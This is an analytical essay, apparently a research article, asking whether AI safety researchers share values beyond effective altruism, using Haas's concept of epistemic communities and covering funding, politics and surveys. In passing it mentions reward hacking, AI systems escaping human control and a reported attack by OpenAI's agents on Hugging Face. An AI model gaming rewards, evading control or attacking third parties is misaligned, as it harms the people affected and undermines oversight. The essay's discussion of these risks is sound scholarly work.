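# Shared Values and Motivations Among AI Safety Researchers Beyond Effective Altruism

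## AI safety researchers, effective altruism and the question of shared values

AI safety research aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers study how an AI system could act against its makers' intentions, how criminals or states could misuse one, and which rules and institutions would make either less likely. Many of the field's early members came to it through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how time and money can do the most good, and outsiders often equate the two. The field has since expanded to include university scientists, company engineers, civil servants and staff of Chinese research institutes. It is an open question whether such a mixed group still shares any values.

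### What the researchers do, and how many there are

Under the broadest and simplest definition, a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce the harms that AI systems cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine this definition in *What Is AI Safety?* and find it appealing, but it clashes with the way many people in the field talk, which is mainly about catastrophes. They note that the main reason given for creating the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss technical work, is that powerful AI with the wrong goals may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. Here, "AI safety researcher" means a person whose main work is to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, whether they work for a university, company, non-profit, think tank or government.

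Much technical AI safety work descends from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which set out five problems: unwanted side effects, "reward hacking" (a system earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure), the supervision of systems whose work people cannot easily check, safe exploration, and reliable behaviour in conditions unlike those of training. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces three lines of research to this agenda. Alignment researchers try to give a system the goals its designers intend. Control researchers try to stop a system from doing damage even if its goals are bad. Interpretability researchers look inside a model to find out how it produces its answers. Others in the field test models for dangerous abilities, or work on law and policy.

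Nobody has taken a proper census of the field. The most recent figure for alignment and control is "probably around 1,000" people, from *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism. The organisation's *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (February 2026) estimates that a few thousand people work on the most important challenges from AI, a wider category that includes the seizure of power by people who control AI systems. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, counted about 400 people. That count covered more kinds of work than alignment and control, so the field has probably more than doubled since. But all these numbers come from 80,000 Hours, and its co-founder Benjamin Todd has told readers of his newsletter that thousands of people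 work on misalignment alone, which is hard to reconcile with the guide's 1,000.

One outside count covered only the companies. According to a March 2026 Bloomberg column, reprinted in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 among more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the figure was too low but declined to provide their own. The count included people who secure the companies' products or protect users' mental health, not all of whom would fit the definition above.

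### The movements around the field

Effective altruism took shape in the late 2000s. An AFP explainer published in The Standard in October 2026 traces it to the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 argument that if people ought to ruin their clothes to save a drowning child, they ought also to give up comforts to save lives abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. In 2007, two financial professionals, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, started GiveWell to measure how much good charities do. In 2009, the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord began asking people to pledge a tenth of their income. The movement first focused on global poverty and later took up factory farming and global catastrophes, including those that AI might cause.

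Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. Part of the case for it is the number of people who could live in the future. 80,000 Hours explains that one generation per century over 100 million years makes a million generations, so a problem that affects all of them could affect vastly more people than are alive now. Not every effective altruist is a longtermist. Someone who gives to malaria charities because they save the most lives per dollar doesn't need a view about the distant future.

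An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. 80,000 Hours illustrates the idea with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. The second is about 1% worse if we count only people alive today, but far worse if we also count everyone who might have lived afterwards. The example shows why longtermists care so much about extinction, but people who reject longtermism also have a reason to fear it, because it would kill them too.

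The rationalist community is the network around the online forum LessWrong, whose members aim to reason well and hold accurate beliefs. Its central figure is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has argued for about two decades that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person, might kill everyone. Rationalists and effective altruists overlap so much that journalists classify the same people differently. AFP places Yudkowsky with the rationalists, while Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, an NPR guide from September 2026, lists him among the effective altruists. The guide also separates effective altruists, who "generally provide funding", from "safetyists", who do the research and campaigning. This distinction is hard to maintain, because Yudkowsky, whom the guide counts as an effective altruist, co-founded a research institute.

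AI ethics researchers study bias, labour, surveillance, accountability and other harms of AI systems already in use. One of the best known is Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the problems of large language models. Some AI ethics researchers think talk of a future superintelligence distracts from these harms, while others work with safety researchers. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) cites a classification by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh in which relations between the two communities range from "radical confrontation" through disengagement and coexistence to "critical bridging".

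### How the membership changed

The central worry is older than any of these movements. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that "the dominance of the machine" would come nearer as machines grew more capable. For decades, few people made a career of such warnings.

The people who eventually did so came largely from internet forums. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, debated superintelligent machines there, and rationalists later took up the subject on forums of their own. Around 2000, Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, many of today's prominent researchers credit his writings, including a long Harry Potter fan fiction, with their decision to join the field.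 *Whose Safety?* (2026) is more critical of this history. It follows Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who group transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism, longtermism and three related ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL and connect them to a second wave of eugenics. Such a history can show where a set of ideas came from, but it does little to explain what motivates an engineer who joined a government institute last year and has never read the founders.

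Academics brought the subject to a wider audience. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published a thought experiment about an AI whose pursuit of paperclips destroys everything else, and in 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) treats a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico as a landmark, and records that several thousand AI researchers signed the principles from a second conference, held at Asilomar, California, in 2017. Signing took little effort, however, and few of the signatories changed their line of work. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe". *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) still described a "nascent research community" without a conference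 of its own.

Effective altruists paid for much of the growth in between. Public funding agencies had little interest in alignment research, so the non-profits turned to donors who already worried about AI, most of whom had ties to the movement. Transformer estimates that the largest of them, Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so its complaint that the field is too insular comes from a publication with financial ties to the field.

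Many more people entered the field after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and students brought the subject into ordinary computer science departments. Governments set up their own institutes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has contributors from the British, Korean and Japanese institutes, the EU AI Office, India's technology ministry, the Shanghai AI Lab and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, as well as from older non-profits such as the Center for AI Safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Russell and Geoffrey Hinton among its senior advisers, but also the economist Daron Acemoglu, the sociologist Alondra Nelson and the Tsinghua computer scientist Andrew Yao.

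Such lists show who takes part, but not why. Some of the people on them work mostly on other subjects. New employers also sometimes hired people who were already in the field. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI and then founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, went on to lead safety work at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The change in membership makes it unlikely that effective altruism still represents everyone in the field, but it doesn't show whether the newcomers brought different values or only different job titles.

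### Epistemic communities and the first of Haas's elements

Political scientists have a term for experts who shape policy together. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the essay that opened a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, called them an epistemic community: "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain", whose knowledge bears on policy. They may come from many disciplines. What makes them a community is that they share four things:

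1. Principled beliefs, meaning beliefs about what is right or worth protecting that give members a reason to act.
2. Causal beliefs about what produces the problems in their domain, from which they work out what a policy would achieve.
3. Notions of validity, the standards by which they weigh evidence and decide what counts as knowledge.
4. A common policy enterprise, a set of practices directed at the same problems, presumably because they believe that human welfare will benefit.

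One of Haas's examples is the ozone layer. A government that does not understand how ozone damage occurs cannot easily tell what its own interests are, so it asks specialists, and their explanation shapes the goals it adopts.

Several scholars have applied the term to AI safety. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that the ideas of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety united several communities, and trace how these ideas spread through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Whose Safety?* summarises their finding as a community with shared commitments to long-term and catastrophic risk, shared methods and overlapping funders. This describes the part of the field closest to effective altruism well, but it is weaker evidence about people further from it, such as a civil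 servant in Seoul or a professor who has never entered a prize competition.

Researchers can also share a concern about a risk without sharing a value. Two researchers may agree that an AI system could escape human control and kill a great many people, but one fears for her children while the other is thinking of the billions of people who would never be born. They have the same causal belief but apparently different principled beliefs. What follows concerns only the first of Haas's elements, namely whether AI safety researchers share and act on some value beyond effective altruism.

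### Why the answer matters

Experts of this sort control neither money nor votes. *Policy Knowledge* (Haas, 2001) names a reputation for impartial expertise as their main source of power, and they lose it if officials come to see their advice as one movement's doctrine. The US Defense Department already has a slogan for making that charge, "Americanism, not effective altruism", which it posted in September 2026. Safety researchers have a good answer if they act on values that most people share. But if nearly all of them turn out to be effective altruists who don't use the label, governments have some reason to seek a second opinion, though the researchers' technical findings could still be correct.

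These values also affect people who never chose them. The leading AI companies have safety frameworks that set out which dangers oblige them to act, so the people who write the frameworks decide which harms count. *Whose Safety?* points out that the companies designed these frameworks internally rather than through democratic deliberation.

The other danger is a split among people who agree about the risks of AI. They can work together for years without asking why each of them cares, until a government has to choose between two things they value, such as an earlier cure for a disease and more time to make AI systems safe. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) gives a small example of how such a split might look. It describes an October picnic where a couple of dozen people from start-ups, technology companies, non-profits and activist groups discussed slowing AI down. One thought better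 security engineering would achieve a great deal and saw reasons to slow down "without even talking about the end of the world". Another wanted heavy regulation and legal liability, and a third, a protest organiser, wanted a complete stop. Few of them were safety researchers in the sense used here, and they may have disagreed only about how likely disaster is, which is a question of fact. Much of the difficulty is in telling that kind of disagreement from a conflict of values.

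The groups most likely to differ in their values are effective altruists, rationalists, company staff and other researchers who want advanced AI built for its benefits, policy experts who put either humanity or their own country first, scientists in China and in the West, and researchers concerned mainly with justice and the harms AI already causes. These groups overlap. In the early 2010s, people who hoped to build highly intelligent machines for humanity's benefit went to DeepMind partly because they could study alignment there. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says he is not part of effective altruism, yet Karnofsky, who helped start the movement, is his brother-in-law and works at his company. A single researcher may want new medicines, worry about her children, feel loyal to her country and enjoy a hard technical problem, and she may not know which of these motives keeps her at work.

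## How to test whether a group of experts shares principled beliefs

A test of shared values can't rely only on asking researchers what they value, because they may not know their own motives. It also needs a clear definition of a shared value. In his 1992 article, Haas gives a criterion and some examples, but no procedure for testing values. For causal beliefs, he suggests checking whether experts' models contain the same variables and equations, but this doesn't work for values because people don't write them down as equations.

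### What counts as a principled belief

The first of Haas's four elements is "a shared set of normative and principled beliefs, which provide a value-based rationale" for what members do. Members must therefore share the beliefs and act partly because of them. If every expert in a group professes a value but none would work any differently without it, the group doesn't meet the criterion.

Haas didn't define "principled belief" any further. A year later, two other political scientists, Judith Goldstein and Robert Keohane, defined it in *Ideas and Foreign Policy* (1993), which divides ideas into world views, principled beliefs and causal beliefs. World views are the broadest and include the great religions. Principled beliefs are standards for telling right from wrong or just from unjust, such as the belief that slavery is wrong. A belief about how doctors could eliminate smallpox is causal.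 Principled beliefs come between a world view and a decision. A Christian and an atheist can both believe that slavery is wrong, and both still need causal beliefs about how to end it.

One person can hold both kinds of belief about the same subject and keep them apart. Haas mentions C. Everett Koop, the US Surgeon General for most of the 1980s, who personally opposed abortion but resisted political pressure to publicly oppose it on medical grounds. AI safety researchers who think it wrong to build a superintelligence face a similar temptation to overestimate the chance that it would end in disaster, while those who long for its benefits have a motive to underestimate that chance.

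Haas uses the two kinds of belief to sort the groups that try to influence policy:

| | Shared causal beliefs | No shared causal beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared principled beliefs** | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
| **No shared principled beliefs** | Disciplines and professions | Legislators, government agencies and coalitions of officials |

If AI safety researchers agree on how AI could cause a catastrophe but share no values, they are a discipline or profession rather than an epistemic community. Economists as a whole are a profession in this sense. Keynesian economists, who work on particular projects that fit their policy views, might be an epistemic community within it.

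If the researchers share a value but no causal beliefs, they are closer to a social movement than to an epistemic community. Haas suggests telling the difference by asking what members would do if the evidence turned against them. He expects an epistemic community to withdraw from the policy debate once anomalies undermine its causal beliefs, and an interest group to carry on. His example is whaling, where whale scientists, industry managers and environmentalists all tried to influence the same decisions. By this standard, safety researchers who learned that no AI system could escape its makers' control should stop advising governments to prevent such an escape, even though they would still think it bad.

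### A shared value in the Mediterranean

Haas developed the idea partly by studying pollution in the Mediterranean. In *Do regimes matter?* (1989) he studied the Mediterranean Action Plan, under which the governments around the sea agreed to protect it. He found that the plan gave power to a group of experts, who then redirected their governments toward new objectives. By working together across borders, these experts also helped bring national policies closer together. Haas later called them an "ecological" epistemic community. They cared about the sea as a living system, not just about one country's beaches or fishing grounds.

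The community's shared value is easiest to see by comparing its members with their allies. Several groups of natural scientists joined the effort to control pollution and shared some of the community's causal beliefs and policy concerns. Haas doesn't count them as members because they lacked its full set of normative and causal beliefs, and he describes such alliances as short-term. For example, a chemist and an ecologist might both campaign for a limit on mercury. An observer could hardly tell them apart until governments adopted the limit, when the chemist would go back to her laboratory and the ecologist would move on to sewage.

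Haas expects that experts who share principled beliefs will tend to choose work that closely reflects those beliefs and join organisations that promote them. The beliefs also inform their advice, and can outweigh the temptation to tell leaders what they want to hear or to say whatever would help their careers. This last effect is important in AI safety, where many of the experts work for the companies whose products they assess. If an expert's advice always matches her employer's interests, it isn't evidence that she holds the beliefs, though she may hold them sincerely.

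It can be hard to tell whether a dispute is about values, even with good access to the people involved. For *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), his study of the ozone layer, Haas drew on more than thirty-five interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi. He found great tension between the epistemic community and its opponents, which he attributed to the opponents' failure to grasp the complexities of the research and modelling. But one scientist he interviewed, affiliated with a non-governmental organisation, called the opponents "Martians" with "a different standard of values".

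### How much unity the concept needs

Later scholars have asked how much a community must have in common, and *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) reviews their criticisms. Claire Dunlop complained that Haas never made clear which of his four elements does most to explain what a community wants. If causal beliefs explain nearly all of it, a group could be effective with very little agreement on values. Ronald Krebs suspected that experts might be pursuing their own professional interests, or reflecting the culture and strategic interests of their home countries. That is a good reason to look for evidence of what motivates experts as well as what they endorse.

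An epistemic community doesn't seem to need complete unity. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) studied the American experts who developed the idea of nuclear arms control and found "several factions that shared common ground" against their intellectual and policy rivals. The experts still helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. The several groups in AI safety might therefore form an epistemic community despite their differences. But people can unite against a rival without agreeing on anything else, so common ground of this kind need not include a shared value.

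Cross thinks epistemic communities vary in strength, and that researchers should ask how strong one is, not only whether it exists. She suggests that more cohesive communities will probably have more influence. Cohesion comes largely from training, personal relationships and a common professional identity, and people who have these can get past disagreements on substance. She offers this as a hypothesis for others to test. But cohesion is different from agreement on values. AI safety researchers who have spent years at the same workshops may trust one another and still want different things from AI.

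Cross also says that an epistemic community's policy goals must come from its expert knowledge, because otherwise the community loses authority with governments. She treats shared values that come from idealism as the mark of an advocacy network. Although this seems to conflict with Haas, who insists on shared values, the two views are compatible if values determine which harms the experts want to prevent and knowledge determines what they recommend. A doctor's wish to save lives doesn't make her diagnosis less reliable, as long as she would change it if the test results changed.

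### Three kinds of agreement

People can agree in at least three ways, and a survey or a joint statement can easily mix them up.

In the simplest case, experts hold the same value for the same reason. Two researchers might both want to protect people alive today because they think each person's life matters for that person's own sake. Agreement this deep is possible within a small movement but unlikely across a field that includes Chinese engineers, British civil servants and Californian philosophers.

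People can also hold the same value for different reasons. The philosopher John Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he asked how a society could be stable when its citizens have different religions and philosophies, and answered that they could all accept the same principles of justice, each for reasons found in their own doctrine. He contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that lasts only as long as the balance of power does. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both thought a ruler should uphold the true faith and repress heresy, so where they tolerated each other, either side would have stopped once it was strong enough. In an overlapping consensus, people keep to the principle even when they could abandon it without consequence, because they believe in it.

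People can also reach the same conclusion from different values. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement, and gave the protection of endangered species as an example. Some people believe we have obligations to nature itself, others care about the stability of ecosystems that humans depend on, and others hope that an obscure plant will provide a medicine. They can all support the same law, and Sunstein thinks it is often wise for them not to argue about their reasons. But they would disagree about protecting a species that is of no use to anyone.

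Agreement on both the value and the reason for it would clearly satisfy Haas's requirement. An overlapping consensus should too, because Haas asks for shared beliefs about what is right and doesn't ask that members derive them from the same philosophy. Goldstein and Keohane's account supports this reading, since people with different world views can arrive at the same principled belief.

An incompletely theorized agreement does not satisfy Haas's first element, shared principled beliefs. Its members share a conclusion about what to do, which belongs to his fourth element, the common policy enterprise. If a shared conclusion were enough, Haas would have had no reason to exclude the scientists who helped to clean up the Mediterranean.

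This classification is difficult because the same phrase can describe a value or a conclusion. "Humans should stay in control of AI" is a value for someone who thinks people have a right to govern themselves, but a conclusion for someone who only wants to stay alive and sees human control as the way to do so. One way to tell the difference is to ask researchers whether they would object if an AI system took over the world and kept everyone safe, healthy and rich. Those who would object value human control for itself, and those who would be content want it as a means. If a field is split evenly between the two, its members have an incompletely theorized agreement on human control, even if they all strongly endorse it.

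An overlapping consensus can also break down because people hold the shared value for different reasons. Two people may both value human control, one because she believes in democracy and the other because his religion gives humans authority over what they make. They could disagree about a system controlled by a dictator. They would still share a value, but it would be narrower than the term "human control" suggests.

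### Four checks for a candidate value

The following checks restate Haas's criterion as questions that can be answered with evidence. They are an interpretation of his article, and he did not propose them.

1. Extent: does every main group in the field hold the value? This comes from Haas's word "shared". It doesn't require every individual to agree, but a value that one whole group rejects is not common to the field.
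2. Motive: is the value a reason they act? This comes from his phrase "value-based rationale". It need not be anyone's only reason, or the strongest.
3. Distinctness: does the value help to set them apart from outsiders? Haas says that a combination of features, shared principled beliefs among them, distinguishes an epistemic community from other groups.
4. Guidance: does the value favour an option when two good things conflict? This comes from his claim that principled beliefs inform advice and can outweigh pressure to advise something else.

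A value can fail the distinctness check and still count, because Haas requires only that a group's combination of beliefs be distinctive. Nearly everyone would prefer not to get skin cancer from a damaged ozone layer. The ozone experts were distinctive because they combined concerns like this with particular beliefs about chlorine in the stratosphere and a plan for regulating the chemicals that put it there. AI safety researchers could likewise share a value with most people but be unusual in what they know and do about it.

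Values that everybody holds are not enough on their own, though. Haas says that disciplines lack the shared normative commitments of an epistemic community. Every discipline shares the values that everybody holds, so if those were enough, no discipline would lack such commitments and his distinction would fail. A common value is stronger evidence if the group gives it unusual weight, for example by making sacrifices for it that other people refuse to make. If every candidate value failed the distinctness check and the researchers gave none of them unusual weight, AI safety would look more like a profession with decent members than an epistemic community.

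To illustrate the checks, suppose a field has 100 researchers, 95 of whom say that humans should stay in control of advanced AI. Someone then asks the 95 to choose between a slower AI project shared by several countries and a faster one run by their own government. Fifty choose the shared project and 45 choose the national one.

Even with 95 of 100 researchers in favor, whether human control passes on extent depends on who the other five are. It passes if they are scattered across the field, but fails if they are the only five who entered the field because they want advanced AI built for its benefits, since a whole group then rejects the value. The 95 yes answers also aren't evidence of motive, because researchers can say yes without giving anything up.

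Whether the split of 50 to 45 shows a failure of guidance also depends on the reasons behind it. The 45 may believe that a rival country would win the race against a slow project and then lose control of its own system. In that case, they value human control as much as the 50 do but disagree about which project is more likely to preserve it. To find out, the questioner can ask again which project they would choose if everyone knew that the national one was more likely to end with humans losing control.

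If 35 of the 45 switch, then 85 of the 95 favour the shared project, and most of the original split was about facts. Human control passes the guidance check, at least for this choice. If only five switch, 40 researchers still prefer the national project despite the greater danger, probably because they put their country's advantage first. In that case, the field agrees on human control only when it doesn't conflict with national loyalty. Sunstein noticed the same pattern among people who all think murder is wrong but disagree about abortion, because they accept a general principle without having settled what it requires.

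One such result wouldn't be decisive, because people sometimes let a value they hold sincerely give way to another, as when someone breaks a promise so they can help at an accident. But a value that always gave way to others, or that led half the field to one conclusion and half to the opposite one even given the same facts, would poorly explain what the field does. How researchers weigh human control against other goods is a separate question that requires evidence about that value.

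### What a signature can reveal

The best-known sign of agreement about AI risk is the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. It says that the world should give priority to lowering the chance that AI wipes out humanity, as it should for other large dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisation said that people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it had kept the statement short to open up discussion.

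The statement was short, which made it easy to sign but also makes it poor evidence of the signatories' values. A longtermist and a worried mother could both sign it. A company head could sign because he feared extinction, because he hoped for regulation that his competitors would find harder to meet, or both. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, signed it and wrote a few days later that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had taken the sentence to mean that AI, like pandemics and nuclear war, was worth taking seriously. So the signatories did not even all share the causal belief that most readers saw in the statement, that AI could cause human extinction.

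The statement also puts AI beside pandemics and nuclear war but gives no guidance on how much money, medical progress or national advantage anyone should give up to reduce the risk. Someone who wanted to halt AI development and someone who wanted to build AI first could both sign it. This makes the statement a good example of an incompletely theorized agreement. It was useful because it showed governments that many prominent people considered the subject serious, but other evidence would be needed to show that any of them agreed on why.

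### Inferring values from money or from leaders

Receiving money from effective altruists also does not show that a researcher was an effective altruist. A donor's values explain why the donor gives, and a scientist who wanted to study alignment in the early years had few other places to apply for funding.

Haas cites research showing that funding agencies and career prospects influence which questions specialists study, but he doesn't think money determines what they believe. In the ozone case, atmospheric scientists employed by industry kept their scientific beliefs even when these conflicted with their company's immediate economic needs. Those were beliefs about cause and effect, so the example doesn't prove that values are equally independent of pay. A list of grants is better evidence of shared beliefs if the donor chose recipients partly for their outlook, because then the money would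 have gone to people who already agreed.

Observers also tend to mistake the leaders' values for those of the whole field, and using Haas's method makes this more likely. He recommends looking for members among the respected experts who appear repeatedly on delegation lists or write background reports for diplomats, then studying their early publications, testimony, speeches, biographies and interviews. This suits the relatively small communities he had in mind. But in a field as large as AI safety, the people who testify and give speeches are mostly founders, company heads and professors. Their careers are unusual, and they often need to please investors, voters or donors. Junior engineers at the same organisations may have joined for other reasons, such as interest in the problem or living nearby.

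Surveys reach more of these people, and the next section uses some to examine how far effective altruism accounts for the field. But surveys record what people say, and a respondent gives up as little by ticking "reducing extinction risk" as by signing a statement. Choices that require a sacrifice are better evidence of motive. A researcher who leaves a well-paid job because her company dropped a safety commitment has shown that she cares about something more than the salary. Someone still has to ask her what it was, because she may have been protecting future generations, her children, or her own reputation for keeping her word.

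## How far effective altruism accounts for the field

In September 2026 the Trump administration began telling Americans that the people who warn about AI are effective altruists, and that this is a reason not to listen to them. Critics on the left had said similar things for years. The claim that AI safety is effective altruism under another name can mean that effective altruists built the field, that they still make up most of it, or that their values motivate even researchers outside the movement. Hardly anyone disputes that they built much of the field. Their current share of it and their influence on other researchers' motives are much harder to establish.

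### The administration's campaign

After Dario Amodei and other company heads called for slower AI development, the Defense Department answered with "Americanism, not effective altruism". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports what officials and advisers said that week. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, traced the push for AI safety to "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that organisations linked to effective altruism belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose regulations could handicap the United States. Trump wrote that the critics would soon turn out to be serving people who don't have America's interests at heart, according to Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026).

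Later in the month, a memo circulated in the White House. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026), citing Axios, reports that it called the movement catastrophist, globalist and sectarian. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that a White House memo, probably the same one, also accused effective altruists of preferring "shrimp over families", presumably a dig at the movement's work on animal welfare.

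By October the administration's allies wanted AI companies to be audited by large consulting firms rather than by the San Francisco non-profits that had worked with the companies for years, according to World Journal's *川普盟友將提出AI危險警告的倡議聲音 變得邊緣化*, which summarises a Washington Post report. Sacks singled out METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, as too close to Anthropic to be independent. Soon afterwards Anthropic announced an external evaluation team with the consulting firm Accenture.

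Sacks's complaint about METR is the most serious part of the case because it doesn't depend on anyone's philosophy. An evaluator who shares friends and donors with a company may go easy on it even if she wants to prevent a disaster. Governments can deal with that by using several evaluators. But the same worry applies to an accounting firm that wants the company's business next year, and the complaint isn't evidence that METR's staff are all effective altruists.

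### The argument from networks

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, has made the most detailed attempt to prove the wider claim. It alleges that effective altruists planned a campaign to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown, and that the campaign used an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, an open letter from laboratory staff and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon.

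Its evidence is a series of personal, organisational and funding connections. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI control, published the first independent investigation of the attack. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, started an effective altruism society in Exeter in 2015 and set up METR inside an organisation that Paul Christiano had founded. One of the investigation's authors had worked at Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder of AI work, and another at two research groups that effective altruists funded. Redwood's main donors include Coefficient Giving and a fund connected to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

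A student who founds an effective altruism society probably holds the movement's values, at least at the time. Other facts the newspaper lists, such as marriages and former partners, are much weaker evidence of a person's values. An account on the Effective Altruism Forum shows only that someone wanted to post there.

The larger problem is inferring a plan from connections. Suppose nine in ten independent safety organisations have a founder or donor with ties to effective altruism, because few other people would pay for the work in its early years. A reporter who investigates any safety report will then find such ties nine times in ten, whether the people behind it coordinated a campaign or did what specialists do after an accident in their field. Finding them therefore doesn't show which of the two happened. The newspaper does have one sign of planning, a press interview with Coxon that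 appeared 18 minutes before his own announcement. This shows that he arranged publicity, but it doesn't show why he acted. We also learn little about the 1,300 employees who signed the open letter from knowing who donated to the two non-profits that helped with it.

### Critics on the left, and the replies

People who oppose the administration often agree with it about who shaped AI safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* states neutrally that effective altruism heavily influences the field's direction by treating the prevention of existential risk as a long-term moral priority. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* is more hostile, arguing that the movement gives the very rich moral permission to pursue wealth and power, though it grants that this isn't true of everyone interested in the movement. The two sets of critics disagree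 about whether effective altruism serves American billionaires or America's rivals, but neither bases its case on asking researchers why they do the work.

The movement's leaders have mainly replied that they do much else besides AI safety. Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in November 2026 that it would be "false to say EA is AI safety". He accepted that AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but said global health and development had received much more money for many years. Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, reports that donors have given more than $2.6 billion to charities recommended by GiveWell, which estimates that the money will save more than 340,000 lives.

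These figures show that most of effective altruism isn't AI safety, but they don't establish whether most of the AI safety field belongs to effective altruism.

The Economist raised another objection in an editorial published in the Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*. It complained that critics who want to outpace China "find it easier to play the nerd than the ball", meaning that they attack the movement without addressing its argument about risk. The editorial also criticises effective altruists, saying their calculations downplay ordinary duties such as keeping promises and looking after one's family. But people with an odd philosophy can still be right about the dangers of AI.

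Many people also fear AI without sharing effective altruism's values. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Very few of them can be effective altruists. But worrying about AI is very different from spending a career on the problem, and people who do that might still have unusual reasons.

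### A study of the field's culture

The most careful scholarly version of the claim comes from Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues, who began their research at Princeton in spring 2022. As Ahmed (2023) explains in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, they read the founding texts on existential risk and traced their relationship to longtermism and effective altruism. They then identified the research, fellowships and institutions that the field's funders supported.

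The researchers found a set of closely connected communities in which these ideas were foundational. A student might read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, look for people to discuss it with on a forum, and find a job at OpenAI through 80,000 Hours' career advice. The researchers also saw prize competitions, some offering up to $1 million in total, moving into academic computer science conferences as part of an effort to make the subject respectable there.

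Ahmed and her colleagues start from the ideas and the funding, and define their community as the people whom effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk drew together. Its members can therefore be expected to share these interests. This approach is good for studying how ideas spread, but poor for estimating how many researchers believe them.

Ahmed reports one estimate of how many AI safety advocates belong to these communities. Early in the project she heard a talk by Sam Bowman, a New York University professor who had gone to work at Anthropic, and understood from it that they were the majority. This was an insider's impression rather than a count, and the field has grown a great deal since. She adds that a growing number of entrants have no affiliation with the communities' ideas, although they still have to pass through institutions that those ideas shaped. *Whose Safety?* omits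 this qualification from its summary of the study.

It isn't clear how much passing through such institutions changes a person's values. An atheist who trains as a doctor at a Catholic hospital learns its routines but may well remain an atheist. Some newcomers to AI safety probably come to care about future generations because their colleagues do, while others probably learn terms like "x-risk" without changing what they care about.

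Even a large overlap in membership wouldn't show that effective altruism brought people to AI safety. Theodore Lechterman, a philosophy professor, suggests in The Standard's *Effective Altruism* that the movement's reliance on data makes it more appealing to people who already base their decisions on data, which would include many engineers and software developers. These people are also the most likely to find AI interesting. They could come to effective altruism and AI safety independently.

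### Comparing researchers with effective altruists

In 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and, separately, about 250 effective altruists who did not work on technical alignment. The two groups can be compared directly, but only as they were in 2024. Most of the researchers did not expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) within five years.

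About 80% of the effective altruists called themselves progressive to some extent, compared with about 55% of the alignment researchers. Only two of the effective altruists and four of the researchers were conservative. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce a 25-point gap in samples of this size.

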